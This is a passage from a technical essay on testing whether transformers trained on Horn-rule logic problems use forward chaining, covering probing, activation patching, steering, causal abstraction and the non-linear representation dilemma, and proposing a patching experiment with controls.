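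The explanation based on written proofs relies on joint training, in which the same problem tokens are used for both the direct answer and the forward-chaining proof. Each proof step must state a new conclusion that follows logically, so a record of which propositions are provable would help the network avoid false steps. The hidden states might encode C's status for this purpose, while the direct answer about D depends on something else.

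The training loss makes this more plausible. It averages over all output tokens, and Vompa and Tammet note that long proofs will dominate this average because they have many more tokens than direct answers. Much of the training signal that shaped the problem's hidden states may therefore have come from the proofs.

On the other hand, a network that is writing a proof can read its earlier conclusions from the text, so it has less need to store them in the problem statement. Joint training also made the direct answers much more accurate, so they clearly benefit from the shared weights or hidden states. But the benefit need not come from stored conclusions, since practice at writing proofs might, for example, teach the network to match premises with conclusions more reliably.

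The rise in F1 with the number of layers doesn't settle the question, because additional layers improved both kinds of output. Vompa and Tammet also trained networks on only one kind of output, and probing these could help. An 8-layer network trained only to write proofs reached 93.2% on LP problems. If its problem tokens showed an equally strong trace, direct answering would not be needed to explain the trace. If a network trained only on direct answers lacked the trace, the written proofs would be the likely source, although that network might also lack it because it deduces less.

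### The best case for the traces

The strongest evidence for the traces is that they change with the problem and the network as forward chaining predicts. In the 8-layer network, the query's status became decodable at later layers when rules had three premises than when they had one, whereas a simple count of rules would be available in the first layers in both cases. F1 and direct accuracy also both rose with the number of layers. Any other explanation has to account for these patterns too.

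This is a good argument against the idea that the traces reflect a surface cue or come from the architecture alone. A probe could plausibly decode a quotient from a random network, since the quotient depends on three numbers in a short prompt, but it is unlikely to decode a conclusion several rounds of inference from the facts.

The reply is weaker against the other explanations. Training also improved the probe scores in the predicted order in the digit networks, with the greatest gain at layer 0 for $B^D$, layer 6 for the quotients and layer 9 for the answer, yet the answer didn't depend on the decoded quotients. A network that ran forward chaining across the problem statement only to write its proofs could show the same rise in F1. Vompa and Tammet would then be right that the network chains forward, but its direct answers might not rely on the result.

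The two kinds of trace also support different parts of the claim. The query trace follows the status that the network has to report, so it is very likely related to the answer. But it shows only when D's status becomes readable, not whether B and C came first. The input format also places a marker for direct mode between the query and the answer, so the network may not produce its answer from the query's final state. The trace across the problem statement does concern B and C, but no evidence yet links it to the answer.

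No result yet covers both at once. In the small problem, D is provable only through C. If the direct answer depends on the stored conclusion, changing C's status to "unprovable" at the problem tokens before the deadline should also change the answer about D.

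## Causal tests for a suspected algorithm

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A probe establishes an association between hidden states and a property. An intervention establishes how changing the hidden state affects the output, at least on the inputs tested. Some ways of changing the hidden state test far more than others, but even a successful intervention doesn't rule out other mechanisms behind the same behaviour.

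### Removing, steering and patching

The simplest intervention removes a direction from the hidden state. If $v$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the new state is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The probe's score is then zero, so the aligned probe would give each affected token a 50% chance of being provable. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing random directions, the network depends on something along $v$, though it might not be provability, because other information can lie along the same direction. If accuracy doesn't fall, the network may have a second copy of the information at another token.

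The aligned probe's direction comes from the output weights, so removing it from the final state of the token that produces the answer would leave "provable" and "unprovable" tied in every problem, whatever algorithm the network used. The test is therefore informative only if the researcher removes the direction from the tokens of the problem statement, before the last layer.

Steering adds a chosen amount $\alpha$ of the direction instead:

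$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Adding $\alpha$ times a probe's "provable" direction to the hidden state for statement C tests whether the network uses C to derive statement D. If it does, pushing C's state towards "provable" should also push the answer about D that way. But a successful push shows only that the direction can influence the output, and the network may never use it in ordinary operation. A large $\alpha$ can also produce a state unlike any that the network produces itself.

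Patching takes the new value from a real run on another problem, the donor. The researcher can copy the donor's whole hidden state or only its component along $v$:

$$h' = h + \big[(h_{\text{donor}} - h) \cdot v\big]\,v$$

If $v$ is (0, 1), the original state (3, −1) and the donor state (−2, 2), the patched state is (3, 2). Copying the whole state is the better way to rule a token out, because it replaces everything in that token's state. Darade and Thorat could therefore conclude that the answer did not depend on their decoded quotients. If a whole-state patch does change the answer, however, the researcher can't tell from it which part of the state was responsible. A patch along one direction is more specific when it works, but it can fail just because the researcher chose the wrong direction.

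### Comparing the network with an algorithm

All these interventions test one piece of information at a time. Causal abstraction compares the network with a complete algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a system to implement a computation. The definition needs a map $\tau$ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ that translates changes to one into changes to the other. For every change $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

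$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

where $N_i$ is the network after the change and $A_{\omega(i)}$ the algorithm after the corresponding one. The two must agree about what would happen under these changes as well as about what does happen.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of an algorithm that adds three digits by adding the first two and then the third. For 1 + 2 + 3, the intermediate sum is 3 and the answer is 6. For 4 + 5 + 6, the intermediate sum is 9. Replacing the first problem's intermediate sum with 9 should give 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct answer to either problem. If a network outputs 12 after the corresponding patch, it matches the algorithm on this test. This kind of patching, where an algorithm is used to predict the result, is called an interchange intervention.

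Researchers rarely know in advance where a network stores the intermediate sum. Distributed alignment search learns this from examples. It rotates the hidden state with an orthogonal matrix $Q$, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates with the donor's, and rotates back:

$$h' = \big[(1-m) \odot hQ + m \odot h_{\text{donor}}Q\big]\,Q^\top$$

The list $m$ has a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the rest. Training adjusts $Q$ so that the patched network gives the answers the algorithm predicts, while the network's weights stay fixed. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches on new pairs of inputs after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

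This method can distinguish between rival algorithms. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to read up to 20 tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens. One candidate algorithm keeps a single count that rises as the network reads and falls as it responds. Another keeps two counts and compares them, and a third keeps no running count but recomputes the total from the input at each step. The recurrent networks, which pass all their information forward in one state, used the single count. The small transformers recomputed the total at each step.

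A Horn-rule network might derive B again each time it uses B instead of relying on a stored copy. Patching the stored copy would then have little effect, even though B mattered to the answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that even when interventions on the network have the effects the algorithm predicts, this agreement does not by itself determine where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

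### Learning or testing a rotation by intervention

The rotation in the aligned probe is fitted to bring hidden states as close together as possible, without using the network's behaviour. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) instead chooses rotations by their effect on behaviour. The method learns one orthogonal matrix, with a scale factor, for each of two networks. During training, it moves part of the rotated state from one network into the other and adjusts the matrices so that the receiving network continues as though it had counted the other network's tokens.

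Grant used this method to exchange counts between the input vectors of recurrent networks and transformers with an accuracy above 0.99. Transfer was poor for the transformers' hidden states, although two standard similarity measures suggested a closer match. The poor transfer makes sense if the transformers recompute the count at each step, because then no single hidden state holds a count to transfer.

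Grant compared two ways of training a rotation for cases where researchers can record one network's hidden states but cannot intervene on that network during training, as with a brain. A rotation trained only to bring states close together, much like a Procrustes fit, transferred the count less well than one also trained on the accessible network's behaviour. So the rotation with the smallest squared error is not necessarily the best one for transferring information that a network uses.

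Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, fitted maps to hidden states and then tested them by intervention. They gave six open models the same texts or images under two prompts, such as a question about a story's topic and one about its emotion. At each layer, they fitted maps from the first prompt's states to the second's. They started with a constant shift, then allowed a Procrustes rotation with overall scaling, separate scaling of each axis, any affine map, and finally a non-linear map.

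They then ran the models on new material under the first prompt, replaced the last prompt token's state at one layer with the output of a fitted map, and checked whether the models answered the second prompt. The constant shift explained most of the change in hidden states and steered the answers substantially. Each more flexible map brought the answers closer to those for the second prompt. A rotation with overall scaling cannot change how states are grouped, and affine maps were the least flexible maps that nearly recovered the grouping the second prompt produces.

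These results compare two prompts at one layer rather than two layers under one prompt, so they don't show that Procrustes alignment fails on logic problems. But because the constant shift is important, the aligned probe is worth repeating with centring, which Vompa and Tammet leave out. The same kind of replacement could also test their view that rotations account for what layers do besides deduction. A researcher could replace every state after layer 5 with the state from layer 4, rotated to fit layer 5. If the rotation leaves out only deduction, the network should lose about one round of deduction and otherwise work normally.

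### The non-linear representation dilemma

Vompa and Tammet give two reasons for not doing causal tracing. Their networks may not use a single algorithm, and there is a result showing that successful tracing with more powerful, non-linear probes is almost meaningless.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if an alignment can use any reversible map, however complicated, every network that meets five assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. The assumptions are:

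1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If a hidden state identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can calculate from that state any intermediate value the algorithm would have. After a swap, the map can compute the algorithm's new answer and output a hidden state that makes the network give the same answer, so the agreement comes from the map. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount a similar, much older problem in philosophy. If any mapping from physical states to computational ones is allowed, it becomes too easy to say that a system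 computes something.

Logic problems of limited length clearly satisfy the first assumption, and the others are plausible for a network that solves the problems correctly. The theorem doesn't cover networks that can't solve their task, but the accompanying experiments do. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people and then say that one gave something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear.

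In tests on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. With a non-linear map, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect agreement throughout training. A test with these maps would therefore have detected the algorithm even in a model that had not learned the task.

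The maps' accuracy was low, however, when the test sentences used names absent from the training data for the maps. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and a map that relies on elaborate calculation from particular inputs may not work on new ones. Testing an alignment on unfamiliar kinds of problems is therefore a useful safeguard. For networks trained on rule-priority (RP) problems, the label-priority (LP) problems already provide such a test.

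The usual reply to the dilemma is to allow only linear or orthogonal maps, which cannot do such calculations. In the same experiment, orthogonal maps came close to perfect agreement only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress. The proof does not apply to these restricted maps, and the alignment in the Horn-rule work is already orthogonal, so the theorem is no reason to avoid a causal test that uses that alignment.

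Restricting the maps to orthogonal ones assumes that the network encodes its intermediate values linearly. In another experiment, a small network judged whether two pairs of inputs matched, meaning that the inputs were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Orthogonal maps located the intermediate comparisons well in the first two layers but much less well in the third, whereas non-linear maps found them in all three. The information may have changed form in the third layer without disappearing. For conclusions about rules, the aligned probe's success gives some reason to expect a linear encoding, but a patch could still fail because the encoding is not linear.

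Linear maps can also succeed when they shouldn't. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how a patch can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that influences the output. They searched for linear alignments in language models and found such false features in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks.

Patching along a single direction can change a model's answer even when the original and donor states differ only in a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose the first number in a two-dimensional hidden state encodes a surface cue that no later layer uses, and the second shifts the answer towards "provable" when it is positive. The original state is (−3, −1) and the donor's is (3, −1), so copying the whole donor state leaves the answer at "unprovable". But patching only along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$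 gives (0, 2). This direction combines both numbers, so the difference in the cue raises the second number from −1 to 2 and changes the answer to "provable".

The aligned direction is at some risk of this because it comes from the output weights and may influence the answer directly. But it is not fitted to make patches succeed, so it is less likely to be such a combination than a direction learned through interventions. Comparing the patch with a copy of the whole state would reveal the error in this example.

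### A proposed test for forward chaining

One possible experiment is to change whether the network treats an intermediate conclusion, B, as provable, and then see whether everything that depends on B changes too. Vompa and Tammet have not carried it out.

The small problem from the beginning has the fact A, the rules "A to B", "B to C", "A and C to D" and "E to F", and the query D. Replacing "A to B" with "E to B" makes B, C and D unprovable without changing the number of tokens or their roles. The researcher runs the network on both versions and patches B's state along the aligned direction, at both of the tokens that mention B. With $q^{(\ell)}$ as the aligned probe's direction at layer $\ell$, the direction to patch is

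$$v = \frac{q^{(\ell)}}{\|q^{(\ell)}\|}$$

The first patch copies B's value from the provable version into the unprovable one at a single layer. If the network chains forward at one round per layer and the patch comes after layer 1, C should become decodable as provable after layer 2 and D after layer 3, and the answer should change to "provable". E and F should not change.

The second patch removes B from the provable version. Here a change at one layer may not be enough, because forward chaining applies "A to B" again in the next round and restores B. The researcher should therefore hold the value at "unprovable" in every later layer, starting before the network has derived C. (The same precaution is worth trying if a single insertion fails, since a network that recalculates each status in every layer would erase it.)

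| Explanation of the trace | After inserting B | After removing B |
|---|---|---|
| The direct answer relies on forward chaining | C becomes provable, and the answer changes | C becomes unprovable, and the answer changes |
| The direct answer relies on rule synthesis | The answer may change | The answer stays "provable" |
| Forward chaining serves only the written proofs | C becomes provable, but the direct answer stays the same | C becomes unprovable, but the direct answer stays the same |
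| Nothing reads B's status | C and the answer stay the same | C and the answer stay the same |

Rule synthesis predicts the effect of the insertion less definitely. By the time of the patch, the network may have combined two rules into "A and B to D". If it applies this rule to every proposition marked as provable, the inserted B would prove D without C. If it applies combined rules only to the given facts, the insertion would have no effect. The removal is the clearer test because a network that has built a rule directly from A to D can prove D without B.

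Backward chaining could also respond to both patches, since a search that starts from D has to check B. Adding the rule "B to G" to both versions would help distinguish it from forward chaining. Forward chaining derives everything that follows from B, so G should change along with C, but a search for a proof of D does not need to consider G.

The insertion can also be repeated at each layer. By the deadlines worked out earlier, an 8-layer network needs B by the end of layer 6 and C by the end of layer 7, so inserting B should stop working at least one layer earlier than inserting C. The gap should be wider if a round takes several layers. If a patch instead influenced the answer directly from whichever layer it was applied at, there would be no reason to expect this order.

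The most important control uses the same patch with a different query. If the query is F, inserting B should leave the answer at "unprovable", because no rule leads from B to F. If the patch changes this answer too, it is steering the output directly. A second control uses random directions. In 256 dimensions, a random direction typically captures only about a sixteenth of the length of the difference between two states, so an ordinary patch along it would be very small. The researcher should instead move the state as far along each random direction as the real patch moved it along $v$.

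Copying B's whole state from the donor is a useful check whether or not the patch along $v$ changes the answer. If copying the whole state changes the answer but the patch along $v$ does not, B's state matters and the aligned direction has missed the relevant part. A reasonable next direction to try is the difference between the average states of provable and unprovable propositions, which may be closer to the direction in which the network writes B's status. If only the patch along $v$ changes the answer, the result may be a parasite feature.

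Testing a network trained only to answer directly would show whether the written proofs cause the trace. If inserting B changes its answers in the predicted way, the proofs aren't needed to explain the effect. A failure would be harder to interpret, because these networks are less accurate. The best of Vompa and Tammet's 8-layer networks without proof training, which had two-way attention and feedforward steps, reached 91.8% on RP but only 62.3% on LP. It was also trained without r2, so it may rely more on shortcuts. The comparison should therefore use RP problems and include only pairs that both networks answer correctly.

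One small problem can illustrate the predictions, but testing them takes thousands of problem pairs. For each pair, an ordinary forward-chaining program can calculate the answer with B added or blocked. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patched answers that match the program's. The pairs should be chosen so that the predicted answer changes in half of them. If it changed in only 10%, a network whose answers were unaffected by patching would score 90%.

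### If the network mixes algorithms

Vompa and Tammet's other reason for caution applies even to a well-designed linear test. If a network chains forward on 60% of problems and uses rule synthesis on the rest, removing B might change 60% of the answers that should change. A network that always chains forward could give the same figure if the aligned direction captured B's status imperfectly. Testing each problem with several donors would help distinguish the two cases, because if the network mixes algorithms, the answers to some problems should change with every donor and the answers to others with none.

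The results also depend on how the network combines the algorithms. A network might run forward chaining and rule synthesis at once and answer "provable" if either finds a proof. Inserting B would then change the answer through forward chaining, but removing it would not, because rule synthesis would still find the proof. Or a network might first combine "A to B" and "B to C" into "A to C" and then chain forward from C. Patching B would then have no effect, which looks like evidence against forward chaining, but patching C would change the answer. The test should therefore cover every conclusion in a proof.

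If the traces at the query token are reliable, removing an intermediate conclusion should change many answers when rules have three premises and few when they have one. The small problem has mostly single-premise rules, so it is less promising for finding forward chaining.

Pîslar and Magliacane (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed a method that assigns different simple algorithms to different inputs. It described a version of GPT-2 trained on two toy tasks more accurately than a single algorithm did. They found a trade-off: the more inputs the algorithms explained, the less closely the network matched them under interventions. For the Horn-rule networks, researchers should assign problems to algorithms before patching, for example by the number of premises. Otherwise they could select the problems on which the patch happened to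 work and report near-perfect agreement.
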